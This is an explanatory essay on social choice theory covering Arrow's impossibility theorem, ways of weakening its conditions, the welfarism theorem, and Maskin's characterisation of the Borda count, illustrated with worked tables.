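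Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles among three strictly ranked options because a cycle needs each option to be somebody's worst, and nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the option between the other two last. Sen generalised this in the 1960s. *"A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions" by Amartya K. Sen* (Mintz-Woo, 2009) explains that majority voting yields an ordering if every set of three options is "value-restricted" and has an odd number of concerned voters, meaning voters who are not indifferent among all three. A set is value-restricted if its concerned voters all agree that a particular option is not the best, or all agree that it is not the worst, or all agree that it is not in the middle.

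When preferences are single-peaked, majority voting is guaranteed to produce a transitive ranking only if the number of voters is odd. For example, two voters who rank the options CAB and BCA have single-peaked preferences along the scale B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, but both voters prefer C to A. In 1980 Hervé Moulin proposed adding a "phantom" voter, whose ranking is the same in every profile, to make the total odd.

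These results suit questions with one dimension, such as the size of a budget. They don't suit questions of distribution. Suppose three selfish people can divide £60 in three ways:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £10 | £20 | £30 |

Their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, so majority voting produces a cycle. Other rules still work, for example ranking divisions by the smallest share. Everyone simply wants more money, so only one profile can arise, and independence, which compares profiles, rules nothing out. The smallest-share rule meets the remaining conditions. But this depends on having a single good. With several goods, people can value the same bundle differently, and Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) report in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* that Arrow's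 theorem holds again for a wide range of economic allocations.

Knowing a little about people's preferences in advance does not remove the problem either. Arrow knew that the theorem does not need an unrestricted domain, and typical proofs require only that people might rank some set of three options in any way.

### What a dictator may leave open

The last condition to drop is the ban on dictators. This allows a variety of rules, because Arrow's dictator settles only the pairs on which that person has a strict preference. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, work out what can happen on the other pairs. They describe a company whose chief executive ranks four projects. If the chief executive is indifferent between two of them, a junior executive may decide. On another such pair, the employees may take a majority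 vote. The company still meets Arrow's Pareto, independence and ordering conditions, provided that these decisions always combine into a consistent ordering. If the chief executive left the three pairs among the same three projects to three different people, their decisions could form a cycle.

So a dictator is necessary for the other conditions but not sufficient. In another of their examples, person 1 is the dictator over x, y and z, and person 2 matters only when person 1 is indifferent among all three. In that case, society is indifferent among all three if person 2 is, and otherwise ranks z above x and y, which are tied. If person 2 is indifferent between y and z, society's ranking of that pair depends on how person 2 ranks x, which violates independence.

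A household is a dictator only if its preferences determine the measure's ranking at every profile. If the ranking agrees with one household's preferences in last year's data, that doesn't make it a dictator, because the household may just have been on the winning side each time.

### Whether weakening Pareto helps

Sen and others have objected to Pareto on moral grounds, for instance because it can conflict with people's right to decide private matters for themselves. These objections might be a reason to give up Pareto if it clashes with independence, but Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that doing so does not rescue independence.

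Wilson replaced Pareto with a much weaker requirement, that no pair of options has a strict ranking fixed in advance. For any x and y, there must be some profile in which society finds x at least as good as y, and some profile in which it finds y at least as good as x. Mossel and Tamuz state the result as follows. With at least three options, an unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, only three kinds of rule remain:

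- universal indifference, where society ties all options in every profile;
- a dictator;
- an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences society always reverses.

Holliday and Kelley (2020) point out in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice without the Pareto principle* that the economist Yasusuke Murakami had proved a version with a dictator or an inverse dictator four years before Wilson. Malawski and Zhou (1994) show in *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* that, under the other conditions, a rule that is not universally indifferent satisfies either weak Pareto or its exact reverse, ranking x below y whenever everyone prefers x to y. Removing Pareto therefore changes little, and Wilson's theorem is essentially Arrow's.

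Wilson then dropped the weak requirement too, which allows society to impose some rankings whatever people want. Suppose a constitution always ranks options A and B above C, D and E. People can still decide between A and B by majority vote, because two options cannot produce a cycle. But within the block of C, D and E, only universal indifference, a dictator or an inverse dictator is possible.

The options must fall into blocks like this because of independence. Say that x "can match" y if society finds x at least as good as y in some profile. Suppose x matches y in one profile and y matches z in another. There is always a third profile in which each person ranks x against y as in the first and y against z as in the second. By independence, society finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z in this profile, so by transitivity x can match z. Options that can match each other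 therefore form a block, and every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one in all profiles.

Weakening both independence and Pareto allows more rules. Coban and Sanver's *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence* uses a version of independence that Donald Campbell and Nick Baigent proposed. If each person's ranking of x and y is the same in two profiles, society may not put x strictly above y in one and y strictly above x in the other, but it may have a strict preference in one and a tie in the other. Many rules meet this condition without concentrating power in one person, and they can also meet a weakened Pareto condition.

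One such rule ranks an option alone at the top if it beats each of the others in a majority vote, and ties all the rest. If no option does this, everything ties. If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the rule can't put x above y in one and y above x in the other, because x and y would both have to win the same majority vote. The rule also never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers. But it ties two losing options even when everyone prefers one of them, so it is of little use for measuring how bad the losers are.

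### Extending Pareto to people who cannot compare

The Pareto criterion can also cause trouble without independence if an analyst extends it to people who have no opinion about the outcomes. For example, one road-safety policy might leave a certain person alive and another might not. If that person cannot compare the two results and everyone else prefers the first, the extended criterion ranks the first as better because nobody objects.

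Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, tests a very cautious form of this idea. For a population of some fixed size n, x is socially better than y if n − 1 people strictly prefer x and the remaining person does not prefer y. "Does not prefer y" includes the case where that person does not exist in one of the two states. Even this produces cycles. Here is Sakamoto's construction for three people, where larger numbers are better and a dash means that the person does not exist:

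| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Two people prefer state 1 to state 2, and the third cannot compare them, so state 1 is better. In the same way, each state is better than the next, down to state 6. But persons 2 and 3 prefer state 6 to state 1, which completes a cycle. The numbers need only represent each person's own order of preference, so the cycle does not depend on comparing utilities between people.

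The corresponding principle for indifference fails as well. If everyone starts at the same level of welfare, removing person 1 leaves the others exactly as they were, so the principle implies that the two states are tied. Bringing person 1 back slightly better off gives another tie for the same reason. After this is done for each person in turn, everyone is better off than at the start. If social indifference is transitive, the last state ties with the first, contrary to weak Pareto.

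Both results need variable populations or incomplete preferences. If the same people exist in every state and each can compare all the states, the person who does not prefer y must be indifferent or prefer x, so the "almost" principle follows from strong Pareto. Ranking states by total utility satisfies that principle without any cycle. Sakamoto's result is therefore no objection to Pareto in an ordinary comparison of tax schedules. It does apply when the same people exist in every state but cannot rank, say, a career as a scholar against one as an artist, provided they can rank better and worse versions of each career.

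One way to avoid the conflict is to give non-existence a fixed welfare level. Sakamoto objects that a low level lets a vast population living just above it outrank a small and happy one, while a high level lets a single person living at it outrank many people who live well but slightly below it. Another way is to apply Pareto only when the population is the same and leave some outcomes unranked. The ranking is then less complete, but this seems safer than treating a missing opinion as consent.

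### Why vNM utilities alone do not help

Sen's 1970 result shows that Arrow's theorem still applies when a rule can use vNM utilities, which reflect strength of preference as well as the rankings that Arrow's rules use. The proof, which Bordes and colleagues give in an appendix, needs two assumptions. The first is independence, restated for utilities. The second is that the zero and unit of utility can't be compared between people, so shifting or stretching one person's utilities must leave the social ranking unchanged.

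Ruth's utilities are 10 for the coast, 4 for the city, 2 for home and 0 for the hills. In another profile, she gives the coast 10 and the city 7. Halving her original utilities and adding 5 gives 10 for the coast, 7 for the city, 6 for home and 5 for the hills. By the second assumption, this doesn't change society's ranking. Her utilities for the coast and the city now equal those in the other profile, so by the first assumption society must rank these two holidays the same way whether she gives the city 4 or 7.

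The same operation works for Tom, and for any two pairs of numbers in the same order, because a shift and a stretch can always turn one pair into the other. So the rule can use only how each person ranks the two options, which makes it the kind of rule Arrow's theorem covers.

Ruth's 4 for the city had meaning only because the hills and the coast fixed the scale. Under independence, we cannot use the hills, so nothing shows how strongly she prefers the coast to the city. Changing the independence condition does not always help. In *An impossibility theorem with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences*, Dhillon and Mertens (1997) reach another impossibility by combining Pareto with a condition modelled on Maskin's monotonicity, which says roughly that a chosen option must stay chosen if it does not fall in anyone's preferences.

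An analyst with vNM utilities therefore has to either use third options to set each person's scale or find numbers that are comparable across people. If such numbers exist, as minutes do for drivers, ranking options by the sum of these numbers satisfies the utility version of independence and all three Pareto conditions. But on an unrestricted domain, that version of independence and Pareto indifference together imply strong neutrality, so the ranking can depend only on people's utilities.

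## Deciding whether anything besides welfare may count

When utilities are comparable between people, as minutes were for the drivers, an analyst still has to decide what else the ranking may use, such as whether a policy violates somebody's rights, who paid for the road, or who needs it most. *Welfarism* is the view that such facts matter only through their effect on people's welfare. Few analysts adopt it deliberately, but accepting both Pareto indifference and independence commits them to it.

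### The welfarism theorem

A profile is now a list of utility functions, one per person, and U(x) is the list of everyone's welfare levels under option x. The rule turns every such profile into a transitive social ranking of at least three options. Independence, restated for utilities, requires that society rank x and y the same way in two profiles U and U\* if U(x) = U\*(x) and U(y) = U\*(y).

*Strong neutrality* also links different pairs of options. If U(x) = U\*(z) and U(y) = U\*(w), society must rank x against y in U as it ranks z against w in U\*. To derive it from Pareto indifference and independence, suppose that x and y have the welfare levels u and v in profile U, and that z and w have the same levels in U\*. An unrestricted domain lets us construct a profile between the two:

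| Profile | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | u | v | anything | anything |
| Constructed | u | v | u | v |
| U\* | anything | anything | u | v |

1. Society ranks x and y the same way in U and in the constructed profile, because their welfare levels are the same in both (independence).
2. In the constructed profile, x ties with z and y ties with w (Pareto indifference). Since the social ranking is transitive, society ranks z against w as it ranks x against y.
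3. Society ranks z and w the same way in the constructed profile and in U\* (independence).

The proof takes more steps if the pairs share options. In the hardest case x and y swap levels, so that x has v and y has u in U\*. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, use a spare option for this case. They move the levels u from x to the spare option, then v from y to x, then u from the spare option to y. Each move repeats the steps above for one option at a time.

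Conversely, strong neutrality implies both conditions. Setting z = x and w = y gives independence. If everyone has the same welfare under x and y, then comparing x with y has the same welfare pattern as comparing y with itself, so x and y must tie, as Pareto indifference requires.

It follows that a single ranking of lists of welfare levels gives the social ranking in every profile. Comparing (40, 100) with (70, 80) requires no information about what the two options are or which is the status quo.

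Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, show that the theorem still excludes other facts when the set-up lets them vary. Their profiles also record facts about each option, such as whether the press is free, and about each person, such as whether they work hard. They weaken independence so that it applies only when both the welfare levels and the facts for x and y match in the two profiles, which leaves a rule free to use the facts. In the constructed profile, z and w can have the same welfare levels as x and y but different facts, and Pareto indifference still ties x with z and y with w. A further profile then gives x and y the new facts too, without changing their ranking.

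A similar theorem holds for rules that choose options without ranking them. Gonczarowski and Segev similarly prove that an inefficiency measure is neutral if it satisfies Pareto indifference and ignores dominated options.

### Adding up welfare or putting the worst off first

The theorem does not determine how to rank the lists of welfare levels. That depends largely on which comparisons between people the utilities support. d'Aspremont and Gevers start with independence, strong Pareto (including Pareto indifference) and *anonymity*, which requires the social ranking to stay the same when people exchange utility functions. They then consider what happens if only gains, or only levels, are comparable. Take these two options:

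| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Q | 60 | 70 | 130 |

If we can compare one person's gain with another's loss but not their utility levels, the only rule left is the utilitarian one, which ranks P above Q because P has the higher total. A rule that favours the worst off would rank Q above P. But adding 100 to both of person 1's utilities leaves every gain and loss unchanged and makes person 2 the worst off under both options, so the same rule would then rank P above Q.

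If we can compare welfare levels but not gains, we cannot rank options by total welfare. Person 2's 100 then means only that this is the highest of the four levels, so we could replace it with 71. That would reduce P's total to 111 and put Q ahead. d'Aspremont and Gevers add the condition that people who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the ranking. Then, in every conflict between two people where one is worse off under both options and nobody else is affected, the rule must either always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. Excluding rules that always favour the better off leaves *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people under each option and, if they tie, the next worst off, and so on.

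Leximin protects the worst off, but it lets a tiny gain for one person outweigh large losses for a thousand others, provided they all remain better off than that person. Utilitarianism, by contrast, ignores how welfare is distributed. Leximin needs less information, but d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that this is a reason to choose it, because anyone who can compare levels of welfare can probably compare gains with little extra effort. If both levels and gains are comparable, other rules become possible, such as adding the lowest utility to the average.

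Engineers use the theorem to design automated systems. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give the example of a grid operator who must reduce the output of customers with solar panels because the lines cannot carry it all. The operator could minimise the total power lost, minimise the largest individual loss, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the accepted outputs. The last rule never cuts anyone off completely. All three are welfarist if each customer's loss or accepted output measures that customer's welfare.

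Independence also causes a problem if the units of welfare can change. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, consider a rule that adds utilities unless somebody is below a threshold, in which case it puts the worst off first. With a threshold of 30, the rule ranks (40, 70) above (50, 50). If everyone's welfare halves, the options become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the rule ranks the second option higher. If the analyst then uses a unit half as large, the threshold becomes 60 and the utilities are again (40, 70) and (50, 50). The second option should stay ahead, because a change of unit should not alter the ranking. But independence requires the first option to be ahead, because the utilities are the same as in the original profile. Morreau and Weymark propose recording the unit along with the utilities and applying independence only between profiles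 that use the same unit. Analysts already do something similar when they state whether a poverty line is in pounds or pence.

### Rights, history and need

Sen argued against welfarism with an example from 1979. In x, person 1 is hungry and person 2 is rich. In y, some of person 2's food goes to person 1. In z, no food changes hands, but person 1, a sadist, tortures person 2.

| Person | x: no change | y: food | z: torture |
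|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Since y and z give the same welfare levels, Pareto indifference ranks them as equally good. So if moving the food is better than x, the torture is too. Sen concluded that we should give up Pareto indifference.

Blackorby and colleagues defend it with the principle that an option can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Without this principle, they argue, society might make changes that help nobody and perhaps harm everybody. Ranking y above z breaks the principle, because neither person is better off in y. They also think the example horrifies us because of what torture does to people's welfare. Victims suffer for years, torturing others cannot relieve hunger, and a law allowing such acts would encourage more of them.

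These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever encounter the numbers in the table, but they don't show what to do if someone did. The defence also needs a broad idea of welfare that covers everything that makes a whole life go well, including freedom and understanding. Blackorby and colleagues accept that their conditions would lose much of their appeal without it. Most measures use something far narrower. If the utilities come from incomes, travel times or parents' ranked lists of schools, two options with equal utilities may differ in ways that matter a lot to the people concerned. Sen adds that people who have little hope often learn to want little, so utilities based on their desires understate how badly off they are.

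Welfarism excludes several common considerations. A welfarist rule cannot take into account whether someone earned their wealth or stole it. It cannot give a disabled person a further claim on resources if that person's welfare is already the same as everyone else's. It can respect a right only as far as doing so serves people's welfare. (Sen's conflict between Pareto and private rights, known as the "Paretian liberal", does not depend on independence.)

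Hard work cannot count either. A welfarist rule could still count person 1's utility double, and someone might defend this because person 1 works harder than the others. Blackorby and colleagues therefore require the ranking to stay the same if people exchange both their utilities and their personal characteristics. On its own, this version of anonymity would let a rule reward hard work, whoever does it. But the welfarism theorem has already removed personal characteristics from the rule, so the two together require the rule to treat everyone's utility equally.

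### Peter, Paul and independence on its own

Independence alone excludes none of these facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor in state S, and state T results from transferring a little of Peter's wealth to Paul. In another state, S\*, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and T\* again results from transferring wealth from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer in both cases and Peter opposes it.

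Arrow's independence requires society to keep its ranking of S and T as long as Peter and Paul rank these two states as before. It requires the same for S\* and T\*, but it doesn't link the two pairs. A rule can therefore approve the transfer from rich to poor and reject the transfer from poor to rich. Strong neutrality, applied to rankings, requires society to approve both transfers or neither, because the pattern of preferences is the same in both cases.

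This difficulty disappears when utilities are comparable. Suppose the transfer lowers Peter's utility from 90 to 85 and raises Paul's from 10 to 20 in the first case, and lowers Peter's from 10 to 5 and raises Paul's from 90 to 92 in the second. The welfare levels differ between the cases, so strong neutrality for utilities allows different verdicts, and only the first transfer is an improvement according to either total utility or leximin. The example is therefore an objection to welfarism based on rankings alone, whereas Sen's torture case also applies when utilities are fully comparable.

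For years, writers on social choice disagreed about whether independence implies welfarism. *Welfarism, IIA and arrovian constitutional rules* (Kennelly 1988) showed that they were using two different forms of independence, only one of which implies welfarism. A condition like Arrow's, which constrains only how the same pair of options is ranked across profiles, implies welfarism only when combined with Pareto indifference.

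Nagahisa and Suga (2018), in *Arrovian Social Choice with Non-Welfare Attributes*, find that if utilities are not comparable, we gain very little by keeping independence, dropping Pareto indifference and letting other facts count. They sort options into groups with the same non-welfare attributes, for example options with torture and options without. They require Pareto indifference only within a group, and transitivity only for sets of three options from at most two groups. Even so, the rule has a dictator, and the attributes affect the ranking only where the dictator is indifferent. Letting facts about rights count therefore does not make up for a lack of comparable information about welfare.

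### The single-profile debate

Some economists rejected all conditions that link the rankings in different profiles. The social welfare function that Abram Bergson introduced in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed in 1947 assigns a number to each allocation of goods, given people's tastes. Ian Little argued in 1952 that a change in tastes may well call for a new social ranking, but that the new ranking need not bear any particular relation to the old one. Samuelson wrote in 1967 that Bergson needed only one of the 2,197 possible profiles for three people and three options, and that Arrow's theorem therefore did not apply to him. According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, Arrow had maintained from the start that his result was devastating for the Bergson–Samuelson function.

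In 1976, Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved a version of Arrow's theorem for a single profile of preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality within that profile, which requires society to rank x and y the same way as z and w if people's preferences between the two pairs have the same pattern. They also assumed that every possible pattern of preferences over three options occurs somewhere among the available options. Weak Pareto then implies that one person is a dictator.

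Samuelson thought that neutrality was much too close to the conclusion, and he replied in 1977 with an example. Suppose person 1 has a hundred chocolates, person 2 has none, and moving one chocolate to person 2 would be an improvement. Person 2 also gains and person 1 also loses from every further transfer, so neutrality makes each of them an improvement too, until person 2 has all the chocolates. Samuelson wrote that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

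Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, use a diagram based on Samuelson's to show how quickly dictatorship follows. The argument also works with chocolates, if some allocations leave a few uneaten. Compare three allocations:

| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 53 |
| C | 45 | 54 |

Person 1 prefers A to both B and C, person 2 prefers both B and C to A, and both people prefer C to B. By neutrality, society must rank B and C the same way against A. It can't tie them both with A, because B and C would then tie with each other, although everyone prefers C. So society ranks both above A or both below it. If it ranks them above, person 2 prevails over person 1 here and, by neutrality, in every other disagreement between them. If it ranks them below, person 1 prevails whenever they disagree.

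Samuelson was right about neutrality, but the number of profiles was irrelevant. He had written of Bergson's single profile that "it could be any one". Sen replied that a function that works for any profile has an unrestricted domain and lacks only the conditions that link one profile with another. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and add that Samuelson confused matters by praising Arrow's independence while rejecting neutrality, since independence leads to neutrality in Arrow's proof. By 1983 Arrow himself saw the dispute as being about whether the social rankings of different societies should be consistent with each other.

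How much consistency a measure needs depends on its use. Someone who ranks a few tax reforms once, for one population, can take Little's position. But a statistical office that publishes a welfare measure every year needs its rankings to follow common principles, because readers will compare the reports and could not otherwise interpret a change in the figures. Even so, it may not need as much consistency as independence requires.

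### Kaplow and Shavell's argument

Within a single profile, Pareto indifference alone makes a ranking formally welfarist. Options that don't differ in anyone's welfare tie, so ranking the options also ranks the lists of welfare levels. Blackorby and colleagues point out that this may be a weak constraint, because if every two options differ in someone's welfare, Pareto indifference never applies and a rule could ignore welfare altogether.

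In 2001 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that every non-welfarist way of assessing policies sometimes violates weak Pareto, which far fewer people are willing to give up than Pareto indifference. Their proof assumes that there is some divisible good, such as money, and that giving everyone a little more of it makes everyone better off. It also assumes that the social ranking is continuous in that good, so that if x is strictly better than y, x remains better after any small enough change in the amounts of the good in y.

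A continuous rule might rank the food transfer above the torture, although both give the welfare levels 70 and 80. If each person also receives a small enough sum of money under the torture option, the rule still ranks the food transfer higher. But both people are now better off under the torture option, so the rule violates weak Pareto. The same reasoning applies to any continuous rule that strictly ranks two options in which each person has the same welfare, so weak Pareto and continuity in effect imply Pareto indifference. Hall and colleagues derive a welfarist rule from weak Pareto, independence and a related form of continuity, which concerns small changes in the profile.

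One response is to give up continuity. A rule could rank options by total utility and use rights only to break ties. It would prefer the food transfer to the torture when both have a total utility of 150, and it would never violate weak Pareto. But if the torture also gave each person an extra penny, the rule would choose it, so rights would hardly ever affect the result. For rights to have real weight, the rule must sometimes override a unanimous preference.

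Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang gave a different reply in 2003. Welfarism in the usual sense requires the same ranking of welfare levels in every profile. Kaplow and Shavell's argument concerns one profile at a time, so it allows the ranking to change when people's utilities change. A rule can therefore satisfy Pareto in every profile without being welfarist in the usual sense, if it violates independence. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang constructed such a rule from principles of fairness.

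A numerical example from Hall and colleagues has the same structure, though it is not about fairness. Two agents face costs, so lower numbers are better. The rule divides each agent's cost by the range of that agent's costs over all the options, then adds the results.

| | x | y | z | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 | 4/2 + 2/2 = 3 |
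| Second profile | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (1, 8) | 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 | 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3 |

Within each profile the rule adds up costs with fixed positive weights, so it satisfies all the Pareto conditions. But the weights depend on z, so the tie between x and y in one profile becomes a win for x in the other, even though neither option's costs change. Hall and colleagues count this as a defect, because someone could alter z to favour x. As with the Borda count, the danger is greatest when someone with an interest in the result chooses the options or reports the costs.

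## Using positions in people's rankings

An analyst who has only people's rankings of a finite list of options has no utilities to rescale, but can still get a common scale by counting how many places apart each person puts two options. Maskin argues for relaxing Arrow's independence condition just far enough to allow this.

### What rankings show about strength of preference

The need to prevent vote-splitting does not explain why Arrow's independence forbids the reversal in the first Borda count. Nobody ranks C or D first in either profile, so neither takes first places away from B. Only the evidence about how much voter 1 prefers A to B has changed.

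Maskin makes this precise with an observer who cannot tell three options x, y and z apart in advance. A person's utilities for them are, say, 10, 4 and 0, and the observer thinks each number is equally likely to belong to any of the options. If the person ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y is 10. If z is last, the gap is 6, and if z is first, it is 4. For any three different numbers, the gap is largest when z is in the middle. The observer should therefore expect a stronger preference between x and y when z lies between them, even without knowing the person's utilities.

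The observer cannot tell whether the gap is larger with z first or with z last. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the gap is 4 when z is last and 6 when z is first, the reverse of the previous case. Maskin therefore wants a rule to use only the number of options in between.

Maskin sees no way to check people's answers about how strongly they feel, although asking them directly would be simpler. One can test a ranking by offering the person a choice. The only similar test for utilities uses lotteries, which measure attitudes to risk, and these may differ from strength of preference. People could also exaggerate how strongly they feel, even when there are only two options.

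### The modified condition

Take two options, x and y, and two profiles. Modified independence requires the social ranking of x and y to be the same in both profiles if every person

1. ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
2. places the same number of other options between them in both.

Without the second clause, this condition would be Arrow's independence. The second clause lets the social ranking of x and y also depend on how many options each person places between them, but not on which options those are or on how people rank the options above or below both.

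In the first Borda count, voter 1's switch from ABCD to ACDB increases the number of options between A and B from zero to two, so the second clause fails and the condition allows the reversal. If voter 1 had switched to CABD, A and B would still be next to each other, and the condition would require B to stay ahead. The Borda count always satisfies the condition, because a person who ranks k options between x and y gives the higher one k + 1 more points, wherever the two stand in the ranking.

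Runoff voting violates modified independence. Suppose 40% of voters rank three candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 25% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Kasich has the fewest first places and drops out, and Trump beats Rubio. If the 35% group moves Rubio from first place to last, Kasich has 60% of first places and wins outright. Nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either case, so modified independence requires the same ranking of Kasich and Trump in both.

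Modified independence also forbids some reasonable uses of positions. An analyst might think that people care much more about getting their first choice than about avoiding their last, and award 5, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. Someone who ranks x directly above y would then give x a lead of 4 points if the two are at the top but only 1 if they are at the bottom. Forbidding this makes sense only if the analyst has no such knowledge about people's preferences.

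### The theorem

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets all seven conditions below. The proof assumes that nobody is indifferent between options and that the population is so large that only the share of people with each ranking matters. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that meets the other six, so none of the seven is redundant.

| Condition | Requirement | Rule that breaks only this one |
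|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a transitive ranking for every profile. | Majority rule |
| Modified independence | As stated above. | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | If people exchange rankings, the social ranking stays the same. | A Borda count with more weight for some people |
| Neutrality | If options swap names in everyone's ranking, they swap places in the social ranking. | A Borda count with bonus points for one option |
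| Positive responsiveness | If x rises against y in people's rankings, it does not fall against y socially. If the two were tied and a share of people switch from preferring y to preferring x, x wins. | A tie between all options in every profile |
| Ranking consistency | If the population splits into groups and the rule gives every group the same ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking is also top for the whole population. | A rule for three options, given below |
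| Continuity | If x is socially at least as good as y in profiles that come ever closer to a given profile, it is so in that profile too. | The Borda count, altered at a few profiles where it gives a tie |

These imply weak Pareto and the absence of a dictator. Neutrality here concerns only renaming options throughout a profile and is much weaker than the strong neutrality that leads to welfarism.

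The main idea of the proof is to consider a profile in which a third of people rank the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Suppose the rule put A above B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A only changes which people hold which ranking, so by anonymity the social ranking stays the same. But by neutrality the renaming also puts B above C, and repeating it puts C above A, which completes a cycle. Putting B above A leads to the same contradiction, so A and B must tie.

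Two thirds of the people in this profile rank A one place above B, and one third rank B two places above A. Modified independence implies that A and B tie whenever people divide in this way. Positive responsiveness then implies that A wins if the first group is larger than two thirds and loses if it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same results, because a two-place lead adds twice as many points as a one-place lead. Together, the conditions imply that one person's two-place preference cancels two people's one-place preferences, although none of them involves comparisons between people.

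For other profiles of three options, Maskin shows that if A and B have equal Borda points, the profile is a mixture of four symmetrical profiles in which A and B must tie. (This may require moving C from above both options to below both, which doesn't affect how A and B are ranked under modified independence.) Ranking consistency can't extend these ties to the whole mixture, because it applies only to rankings without ties. So Maskin shifts a few people in each part towards A, which makes every part rank the options A, B, C and, by ranking consistency, puts A first overall. Shifting a few people towards B puts B first instead. As both shifts shrink to nothing, continuity implies that A and B tie. Positive responsiveness then implies that when their points differ, the option with more points ranks higher.

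Maskin (2024), *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, slides from June 2024, gives the same condition and theorem as the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. The slides end with a corollary for rules that need not be continuous, but in the published paper Maskin lists this as an open question and suspects that a version for strict social rankings holds. The published version is the one to rely on.

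### How much the theorem depends on the extra conditions

Ranking consistency and continuity are harder to defend than the other conditions, and they are unnecessary when there are four or more options. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that any rule satisfying modified independence, unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and weak Pareto must then be the Borda count, whether the number of voters is finite or infinite.

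For an infinite electorate, Gendler first shows that the ranking of x and y can depend only on the average number of places by which x leads y. There is a profile in which x leads a third option by half that number on average and the third option leads y by the same amount. By transitivity, halving the average lead doesn't change the result. Any average lead from one to two can arise when everyone ranks x one or two places above y, so Pareto makes x win. Repeated halving or doubling brings any positive lead into that range, so x wins whenever its average lead is positive.

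With three options, other rules remain possible. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet modified independence, Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness but differ from the Borda count. Maskin quotes one of them. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who rank x one or two places above y, and q₁ and q₂ the shares who rank y one or two places above x. The rule puts x above y if

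(6 + p₂ + q₁)(2p₂ − q₁) + (6 + p₁ + q₂)(p₁ − 2q₂) > 0.

The Borda count ranks x above y if (2p₂ − q₁) + (p₁ − 2q₂) > 0. Suppose three of twelve people rank the options xzy, four xyz and five yzx. The Borda count ties x and y, but Gendler's rule puts y ahead, since 6.25 × 0.5 − 6.75 × 0.5 is negative. Nobody has given a reason to prefer Gendler's rule for measuring welfare, so the exception matters little in practice.

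Maskin's proof needs infinitely many voters, while real data come from finitely many people, who may be indifferent between options. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite populations by replacing continuity with a requirement that small changes in preferences not affect the outcome too much. Maskin conjectures that if people may be indifferent, tied options should share their points equally. Jeremiah Kim proved this for three options in 2023.

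Weakening Arrow's independence in a different way leads to Split Cycle, a method for deciding which candidates defeat which. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) derive it in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* by combining a condition they call Coherent IIA with five widely accepted axioms. Since other weakenings also avoid Arrow's impossibility result, the case for the Borda count depends on Maskin's argument about strength of preference.

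Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, object that counting positions gives strength of preference an arbitrary form and assumes that this form is the same for everyone. The objection is sound, because two people who both place one option between x and y may differ enormously in how much they care about getting x rather than y. Nitzan and Nitzan also compare the Borda count with majority rule by how badly each violates the principle behind the other, and find that majority rule's violations are less severe on average. But they compare options one pair at a time and set aside the cycles that majority rule can produce, so their result is little help to an analyst who needs a complete ranking.

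### Near-duplicates

As with the five versions of one tax reform, near-identical options can widen the gap between two others, and this can change the winner. Suppose a town of 100 people is choosing between a tram and a bus line, and 60 prefer the tram. Someone then proposes a second bus line, identical to the first except for slightly less frequent buses, and everyone ranks it directly below the first. Tram supporters still rank the tram one place above the first bus line, but bus supporters now rank that line two places above the tram.

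| Options on the list | Points by which tram supporters favour the tram | Points by which bus supporters favour the first bus line | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram, bus | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | Tram |
| Tram, bus, worse bus | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | Bus |
| Tram, worse tram, bus, worse bus | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 2 = 80 | Tram |

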